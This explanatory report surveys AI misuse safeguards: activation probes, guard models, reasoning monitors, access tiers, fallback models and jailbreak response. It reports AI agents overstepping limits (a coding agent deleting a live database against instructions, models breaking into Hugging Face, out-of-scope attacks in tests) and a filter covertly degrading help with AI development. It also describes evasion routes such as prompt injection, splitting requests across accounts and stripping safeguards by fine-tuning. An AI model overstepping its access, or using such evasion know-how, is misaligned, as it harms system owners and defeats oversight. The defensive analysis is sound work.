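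The probe and the large classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their logits caught more attacks than using either alone. The researchers infer that the probe picks up signals the classifier misses. Anthropic also considers probes harder to fool, because attackers can trick a model into writing something much more easily than they can manipulate its activations.

### The production system

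In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text. The system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's logits, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

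Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four designs, including how much computing power each uses relative to the old one.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
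| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

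The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the production system were no better than the old design, it would still have at most one of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. Attackers also made the fewest attempts against it, so they had less opportunity to find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but its own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The production system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. All of these rates are low, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

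### Probes at other companies

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studied probes that read only the prompt. The best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini model instructed to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The main difficulty was prompt length. A Gemini prompt can contain about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be hidden in the middle of harmless text such as code. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks. The version the researchers chose missed only 3%, because it averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. They trained it only on short prompts. Training on long ones also worked but cost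 22 times as much.

Google's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. If the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, the system uses the probe's classification. It sends prompts with scores in between to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

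The chosen probe was much less reliable against disguised attacks, missing 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts as text, missed 21%. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that activations are difficult to manipulate, but the two companies tested different things. Google's probe had to decide before the model had written anything, whereas Anthropic's keeps checking during the response, when a disguised request may become easier to recognise. A test of Anthropic's probe alone against attackers who know how it works would be useful.

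The newest of these probes comes from Reflection AI, which develops the model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which was built for agents that may work through hundreds of steps with tools. It has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small memory at each token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the session. The researchers divided more than 50,000 sessions into single requests, actions or explanations and labelled each one. Trained on these labels, the probe learned to locate the harm within a session, so an agent can continue if the model refuses a harmful request and moves on to something harmless.

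The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful segments at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. At a stricter 1% threshold, the probe detected 65% and Kimi K3 28%. However, the same automated judge labelled both the training and the test data, which favours a probe trained to reproduce its decisions. The two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%, when they only had to decide whether a session contained any harm. General language models did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

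The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attackers had designed these attacks without the probe in place, so they could not adapt to it.

### Stopping the response in time

A filter can block a response only if it checks the text before the user sees it. Reflection AI's system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. When the probe had its own graphics processor, the model's output fell by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When it shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A probe needs very little arithmetic, but the scheduling around it still takes time.

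*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe can stop a request before the model generates the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, which suits observation better than blocking. An inline probe can also have a time limit. If it doesn't finish in time, the system either lets the response continue ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"). A company worried about biological weapons might choose to fail closed and accept that a technical fault will then interrupt harmless conversations.

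### Guard models and reasoning monitors

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, and only for someone who can read that model's activations. A company that builds a product on another developer's model usually can't read them. It can instead use a guard model, a separate language model that checks the text of prompts and responses for rule violations. Many guard models have downloadable weights.

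Some filters come with a built-in list of harms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains that Meta's Llama Guard 4 judges text by its own list unless the user replaces the categories in the prompt. Shieldstral, a newer guard model, accepts a different policy each time. The paper applied a policy with ten harm labels by asking Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post, so the computation needed rose with the number of labels.

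A guard model may not apply a written policy even when it accepts one as input. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested a guard model called Qwen3Guard-Gen with the policy supplied as context, and the model still sorted text into its original categories. A company that adds an unusual rule to the prompt, such as a ban on one kind of financial advice, might wrongly assume that the guard is enforcing it.

Other guard models are built to follow the user's rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents one that can give a quick verdict or write out its reasoning first. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model for checking the actions of AI agents. The model keeps its policies in an editable tree, selects the branch that applies and then judges the action. A verdict takes 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 if the model must also find the right policy. The model was correct in about 94% of 7,033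 test cases. That accuracy might be good enough for routine content moderation, but an error rate of about 6% would be high for a filter that made the final decision on every exchange.

Reasoning monitors spend more time on each decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that take a developer's policy as input when they run and reason about whether the text violates it. Developers can set how much reasoning the models do and read all of it, which helps them find out why a rule produced a strange result. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, developers can put new rules into effect within hours instead of weeks. On an internal OpenAI test with several policies, the larger model was 46.3% accurate, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

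This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total to safety reasoning. TechInformed adds that, by OpenAI's own account, classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that cost and delay may make it impractical to run a reasoning monitor all the time. OpenAI limits the cost much as Anthropic does. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and only then does a monitor that needs more computing power read it. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic.

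OpenAI used a reasoning monitor to protect its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation. The simulation didn't include people who reword a blocked request and try again, which is the first thing most attackers would do.

| Design | What it reads | Cost or delay | How its rules change |
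|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Prompt and response, separately | 23.7% more computing | Edit the constitution, generate new data, retrain |
| Anthropic's 2026 production system | Activations always, and the text of about 5.5% of exchanges | About 1% more computing | Edit the constitution, generate new data, retrain |
| Google's probes | Activations from the prompt | Less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier | Relabel the data, retrain |
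| Reflection AI's probe | Activations from the prompt and response | 0.6% to 4.8% less output with 64 users | Relabel the data, retrain |
| *Jev-Guard* | An agent's actions and the relevant policy | 58 to 240 milliseconds | Edit the policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and a written policy | Depends on how much it reasons | Edit the policy |

A developer can also use a slow monitor to train a fast one. To label the data for Reflection AI's probe, a language model answered a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy, and the researchers left a segment unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. This process would take far too long during a live conversation, but it happens before release, and the probe can then reproduce most of the judgements almost instantly. When the policy changes, the company has to label the data and train the probe again. In the meantime,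 it could run a reasoning monitor with the new rule on the small share of traffic where the rule matters.

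## Which parts of the system can each one control?

A runtime filter can inspect only the data that passes through the computers it runs on. How dangerous a request is depends largely on facts outside that data, such as whether the user has permission to attack the target server and whether the server's owner has installed last month's security update.

A control boundary is a point where a safeguard can observe something and stop it. The table lists nine, from the decision to train a model to people's use of its answers. Where both methods can act, the filter applies a rule taken from the threat model.

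| Control boundary | What the developer can observe | What it can stop | Which method can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | How capable the model is without safeguards | Every use of the model | Threat modelling |
| Publishing the weights | How easily other people could remove the safeguards | Copies that it could never recall | Threat modelling |
| Account access | Identity, employer, stated purpose | Use by people who don't qualify | Threat modelling sets the conditions, and a filter can apply different rules to each tier |
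| Tools and data | Each action an agent tries to take | The action, before it takes effect | Both |
| Prompt | The request and any attached text | The request, before the model answers | Both |
| The model's computation | Activations | A response in progress | Both |
| Response | The text so far, alongside the prompt | The rest of the response | Both |
| Account history | Stored conversations, for as long as the developer keeps them | Further use of the account | Threat modelling and offline monitoring, helped by the filter's record of what it flagged |
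| The world outside | Attacks that come to light, weaknesses that remain | Nothing directly, though it can help possible victims protect themselves | Threat modelling |

### Before the first prompt

A developer that keeps a model to itself prevents every jailbreak, but also every legitimate use. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners and over 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs. It held the model back because it feared misuse, and how long it did so depended on the state of the filters. When it expanded the project, Anthropic still knew of no developer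 with safeguards robust enough to release such a model widely. By November it was selling Fable 5.2, a model of the same class, to the general public.

An agent's tools form a separate boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a jailbreak of a chatbot without tools may produce forbidden text, but the same jailbreak of a connected agent can make it send, write or execute something. Someone other than the user can also attack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or PDF they control and waiting for the agent to read them.

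Developers can often use something firmer than a classifier here. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes hard enforcement, in which ordinary software applies a precise rule the same way every time, from soft enforcement, in which a model makes a judgement that may be wrong. "Prevent hateful speech" is too vague for hard enforcement, but "This agent may not delete records" is precise enough that the database can reject the command whatever the model outputs. The weakest method, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, is merely to ask the model in its prompt to follow a rule. Such instructions can fail, as when a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing.

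A jailbreak can override an instruction in a prompt, but it can't by itself give an agent a password that the developer withheld. Withholding access doesn't always stop very capable agents, though. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer had no permission to be there.

### During and after the conversation

Filters have the most control between the arrival of the prompt and the end of the response. Fable 5.2, like Fable 5, passes many flagged queries to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 for biology queries. Someone who triggers the filter by accident still gets an answer, and an attacker who triggers it gets a less capable model.

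Misuse may become visible only across a month of exchanges, and the developer can compare them only if it still has them. What it can monitor therefore depends on contracts as much as on software. Anthropic retains Fable 5.2 data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but some business customers have an exemption called zero data retention. For them, Anthropic is building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention, which leaves Anthropic with little history to search.

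A developer can also make a successful jailbreak less damaging by helping to secure systems beyond the provider's own machines. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, which offers free security scans to open-source projects and provides models and engineers to the people who protect power grids and water systems. This work doesn't involve filters, but it matters to the threat model because an exploit is of little use to an attacker once everyone has repaired the flaw it targets.

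### A test for what belongs at runtime

Developers can often address the same risk at several boundaries, so they need a way to choose between them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a test for companies that use AI agents. A rule is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if software can detect the relevant event before it happens, the rule is definite enough to apply without much judgement, and it would be too late to correct a mistake afterwards. As a practical matter, the business must also be able to tolerate the interruption. Rules that fail the test should be handled through system design, human review or a later audit.

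To make a rule concrete enough to test, Koch writes it as a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

*a* is whoever is acting, *x* is the kind of action and *r* is what the action affects. φ is the condition that must hold, and δ is the decision, such as allow, deny or escalate. ε is the record the control leaves, and *o* is the person or team responsible for it.

Koch's worked example is an agent that buys supplies. Software can easily enforce a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, because it can look up the vendor before the order goes out. It can also easily enforce a rule that a human must approve purchases above €5,000. A rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly is hard to enforce this way, because fairness is too open-ended to check automatically. Koch leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

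The paper proposes a method but reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that developers who use the test place their controls better than those who rely on experience. Koch was also writing about company agents rather than jailbreaks. The method is still useful for jailbreaks because trying to fill in the seven items shows which information a filter lacks.

Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to ask for ransomware and a note demanding payment from a hospital. Anthropic bans extortion for every customer, so it makes no difference who is asking. This control belongs at runtime because the evidence is in the prompt and the response, the rule is definite, and nobody can take the program back once the attacker has copied it. The jailbreak disguises the request, which threatens only the software's ability to detect it, and a better classifier is a sensible answer to that.

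Now suppose someone who could be a hired tester or a thief asks for a working exploit against a particular company's payment server. The rule is definite (allow the request if the owner has agreed), and a later correction would again be too late. But φ is now a fact about a contract, and the text can't establish it because either person could type "I have permission". The developer has to establish it earlier, when it decides who gets access.

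### Access tiers and identity checks

An access tier is a version of a model, or a set of permissions, that a developer offers only to users who meet stated conditions. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos still share one underlying model in version 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for approved applicants. The request for an exploit could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos, even though its wording and the model's weights are identical in both cases.

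Because cybersecurity work is dual use, Anthropic blocks most of it on its general models and offers more to people it has checked. Since October, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, there have been three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
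- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised attacks. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test, and must attest that they run background checks.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

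According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage to the physical world are off limits in every tier. The filters keep running, with rules adjusted to the tier, and Anthropic warns that they may still block permitted work.

An identity check can change whether the filter should block a request, even when the text stays the same. The earlier threshold of 1% applies when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the filter should block all anonymous requests for a certain exploit if 5% of the people making them are attackers, but it should allow the same request from vetted users if vetting reduces that share to 0.1%.

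OpenAI's closest equivalent to Mythos is GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained this version of GPT-6 Astra specifically for authorised security research, so it differs from the public model partly in its weights. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first.

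Those customers must belong to Daybreak Red, the stricter of OpenAI's two access tiers for cybersecurity, and then get separate approval for this model. OpenAI also requires API requests to come from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who steals only a key can't use it from an unlisted address. Daybreak Blue, the other tier, is open to individuals and covers defensive work. Blue membership doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model.

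OpenAI's test results for an earlier set of models show how much can depend on the tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the Daybreak Blue version. Some of the gap may come from the specialised model's training, but a security tester in the lower tier would have noticed almost no improvement over the standard model on this kind of work.

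OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task alongside services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is good evidence about agents that stray from their task, but not about dishonest customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model learned to stay "within the scope that researchers set", and a customer can set a scope that includes someone else's server.

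Access tiers in general have the same weakness. Anthropic can verify that a firm exists and tests software for a living, but that doesn't establish who owns the server in a given request. It asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the applicant supplies that confirmation. A respectable firm can also have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. The background checks, frequent key changes and limits on user numbers reduce that risk. Anthropic also normally requires programme members to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

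### Harmless pieces from several accounts

An attacker might instead split a project into ten questions and send each from a different account. The filter then lacks *a*, because the questions appear to come from ten different people. Each question is one that a student might ask, so the filter has nothing suspicious to detect and no definite rule would forbid it.

Koch warns that an agent can look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result, and wants controls that consider the whole sequence. That is feasible when one system runs the agent and keeps its history. If the steps are spread across ten accounts, nobody can put the sequence together until someone realizes the accounts are connected.

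Koch's test rules out a runtime control in this case, which leaves later review. But later review may come too late, since the attacker keeps the answers. The test can rule out a bad place for a control even when no good one exists.

The developer can look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, if it has kept enough data. If it deletes every conversation after 30 days and the attacker asks one question a week, it will never hold more than five of the ten questions at once. Identity checks help more, because they make it hard for one person to get ten accounts. The threat model can also help if it identifies a step that the attacker can't skip and that few honest people ask about. The filter can then block answers about that step for everyone, which makes the other nine answers much less useful.

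### When users run the model themselves

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the user controls every boundary from account access to account history. A company that builds a product on the model may well install its own filter, but an attacker won't. The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake. It can retrain the filters on a hosted model or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

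The developer therefore has to complete all threat modelling before release. It should assume an attacker with no filter to get past, enough time to modify the model, and no account to lose. If the model would give that attacker too much uplift, monitoring it after release can't compensate.

One response is to build the safeguards into the weights, so that every copy includes them. Refusal training already does this, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the removal of safeguards through further training among the known weaknesses of aligned models. Developers can try to make the safeguards harder to remove. They can also restrict the changes customers make through a hosted training service, but this doesn't work once the weights are public. Even a safeguard that no novice can remove may not last long, because one expert can remove it and publish the altered copy for novices to download.

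Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Someone who removes the model's refusals then gets less dangerous information from it. Filtering is most promising for specialised knowledge, such as a particular step in making a pathogen. An attacker who already has the missing documents can give them to the model, but a novice may not know which ones to look for. Filtering is much less promising for cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product.

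The remaining option is to assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and prepare society for their misuse. Project Glasswing was an early attempt at this. Anthropic expected other models to match Mythos Preview before long, possibly under the control of people less interested in safety, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Fixing a software flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, including those who have switched to another provider's model. Mozilla, for example, has already fixed many of the 81 serious flaws that researchers found in its Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber.

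So far the head start has not been enough. When Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission, it acknowledged that its Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that the risk hadn't fallen sufficiently. Protecting people from biological threats is even harder, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months at best. A developer deciding whether to publish a model that could help make a pathogen therefore has much less reason to count on society being ready.

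## How do developers turn a threat model into filter rules and add other layers?

Before a developer can put a filter in front of a model it hosts, someone has to turn the threat model into rules that a classifier can learn. Anthropic published an unusually detailed set of these rules for cybersecurity after it returned Claude Fable 5 to service in July 2026, and it explained why it set each boundary where it did.

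### Four categories of cyber use

The threat model starts from what the language model can do. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected this ability to make the model uniquely attractive to people planning cyberattacks.

A cyberattack usually has several stages. The attacker finds a flaw, writes an exploit for it, breaks in, moves from one machine to another, and finally steals or destroys something. Defenders do much of the same work to find the weak points first. A rule against all hacking would block defenders as well as attackers, but a rule against only the final theft or destruction would let attackers get help with every earlier stage. Anthropic therefore sorted the work into four categories.

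| Category | Examples | Reason for the line | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, removing stolen data, sabotaging power or water supplies | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't | Professionals do this work every day, and only their identity and authorisation distinguish it from a crime | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
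| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public-facing systems, finding flaws that other models can also find, testing encryption protocols | The work mostly serves defence | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, reading security logs, taking malware apart, studying for a certificate | The work has little or no potential for abuse | Allow it, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

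The prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Defenders regularly test whether an intruder could evade their security software or secretly copy data out of their network. Anthropic prohibits help with both because these techniques can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Requests about the same subject can also fall into different categories. Taking a piece of malware apart to see how it works is benign, but fixing a bug in it is prohibited. A classifier therefore has to identify what the user wants to do with the malware, not just the topic.

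Flaw-finding was the hardest case. Attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports of flaws, so even a defender's discovery can help them. But security professionals have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more, and the US government takes the same position. For Fable 5, Anthropic compromised by blocking the automatic writing of exploits, along with searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find. Blocking Fable from finding flaws that many other models could find would mostly inconvenience defenders, because attackers could use those models instead.

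This line moves as other tools improve, so a rule based on uplift can go out of date even if the developer's own model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that did would have given attackers something new. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a model that found it today would add nothing.

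In September 2026, Anthropic changed the rule to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code for any user (*System Card*, 2026). Requests for the next stage of an attack, such as building exploits, malware or attack tools, still trigger the filter, according to Anthropic's help page.

The cyber rules don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each detecting particular kinds of harm. This lets the company adjust one filter without retraining the rest, as it did when it relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August.

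### How wide to make the safety margin

No classifier can draw these lines exactly, so Anthropic uses the safety margin to block anything that doesn't look "very clearly safe", including many benign requests and a large fraction of low-risk ones. It is willing to block more harmless requests when missing a harmful one could do more damage.

The earlier formula for the blocking threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), shows how a threat model affects a filter rule, where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. Suppose that for an older model a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter should then block any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. If a new model can find flaws that no other tool can, and a miss is therefore 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.5%. With the same classifier, the same request with a 2% chance of being harmful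 would reach the old model but not the new one. For every 100 such requests, the new model's filter blocks about 98 harmless ones to stop two harmful ones.

Anthropic has followed this pattern. It widened the margin for Fable 5 and again chose a wider one for Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, while it worked on making the classifiers more accurate and harder to fool. In biology, it judged that Fable 5.1's underlying model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore kept Fable 5's biological safeguards, though it was not certain of this judgement.

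Despite the wider margin, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. A better classifier can achieve this by giving ordinary requests lower scores, further below the threshold. However, the system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic blocks requests in the safety margin on purpose, so the improvement may not include them.

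The filter's effect on ordinary work is easier to measure, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but Fable has stricter safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Biologists had a worse problem, and Anthropic's help page didn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

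### What happens to a blocked request

When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which can handle most ordinary questions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 doesn't reason well enough to complete high-risk requests.

This fallback makes a wide margin more practical because a false positive harms the user less. Suppose the harm of refusing an honest user is 1, the harm of giving them the older model's answer is 0.2, and the harm of missing a harmful request is 19. The best threshold for the estimated probability that a request is harmful is then 5% with refusals and 0.2/(0.2 + 19), or about 1%, with the fallback. The developer can therefore block far more doubtful requests before the inconvenience outweighs the protection.

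The calculation assumes that the older model's answer does no harm. That may not always be true, since paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A developer therefore has to include the older model in its threat model. It also has to reassess the risk whenever it makes a newer model the fallback, because the new fallback will usually be more capable than the last.

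At first, if someone asked Fable 5 for help developing a frontier language model, Anthropic's safeguards could reduce the quality of that help without notice. The programmer Simon Willison reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make these fallbacks visible too. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

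Honest users need to be told when a filter intervenes, because otherwise they may rely on a worse answer without knowing it. But an attacker can use the same notice to learn which wording failed. This is one reason to combine visible blocking with layers that users can't see.

### The layers around the filter

OpenAI organises its layers by the stages of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) covers research, internal use, release to customers, and finally incident response and disclosure. To contain models during research, OpenAI trains them in an environment without internet access, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order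 to stop.

Once employees start using the model, OpenAI monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The main danger in these two stages is what the model might do on its own. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with customers who want to misuse it.

For Astra, OpenAI combined refusal training, classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. It had already strengthened the classifiers for the previous model, GPT-5.6, by adding some that read the model's activations and covering more of the universal jailbreaks its automated red team had found. For Astra it invested further in refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so only about a fifth as many got past this layer. This result applies to the attacks in OpenAI's test set, and a new kind of attack could succeed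 more often.

OpenAI also treats accounts differently depending on their history. Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI says in its safety overview that it trained this adjustable boundary into the model. For high-risk users, the monitoring systems also use more context, which helps detect misuse spread across several conversations. A bad record gives the developer a reason to distrust requests that would otherwise look ordinary, which is the reverse of vetting a customer for an access tier.

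Anthropic uses a similar set of layers and can act against an account without banning it. Before launching one tool, for example, it gave itself the option to disable that tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Developers can also pay outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In November, *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI was raising its bug bounty rewards.

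Finding a jailbreak only helps if someone fixes it quickly. Anthropic said on June 30, when it announced Fable 5's return, that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was of the most severe kind, such as one attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme, and it reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests against new models because an old attack might start working again after retraining.

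Fixing jailbreaks quickly can itself be a safeguard, because a jailbreak that works for two days is much less useful to an attacker than one that works for two months, particularly if the attacker needs help with a long project. When Anthropic argued in 2025 that its protections against CBRN misuse were sufficient, it assessed its rapid response to jailbreaks alongside its classifiers.

### Correcting the threat model

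A threat model includes guesses about who will make which requests, and developers can check those guesses against the filter's logs. Suppose a developer assumes that 5% of people who ask for help scanning public-facing systems are attackers. If missing an attacker is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user, the filter should block a type of request when more than 1% of the people making it are attackers, so it blocks these. Reviewers then read 2,000 of the blocked requests and find four, or 0.2%, that look malicious. That is below the 1% threshold, so on this evidence the filter should allow such requests.

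The reviewers may have missed some attackers, because a careful attacker's request looks like anyone else's. But blocking would make sense again only if they had missed more than 16 among the 2,000. The developer can then ask whether that many hidden attackers is plausible, which is a much easier question than the original one.

Monitoring can also lead developers to revise the threat model's description of the attacker. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminal groups and hacktivists running similar campaigns, so a threat model that assumed only governments could organise them would have been out of date.

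Developers can also make corrections based on jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report included preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. Such a trial measures how much the jailbreak helps someone, while a bug report shows only that it exists. If participants gain little from it, the developer can focus elsewhere.

Stored conversations also let developers look back for misuse if a filter wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that Anthropic could examine only by reviewing the conversations afterwards.

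An ordinary filter's log contains mainly the harms the filter was built to find. If the developer never thought of a certain kind of misuse, the classifier has no category for it and doesn't flag those conversations. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations could miss the omission for years.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment, which it began using in June 2026 and described in October, partly addresses this problem. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also writes a sentence explaining its assessment. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

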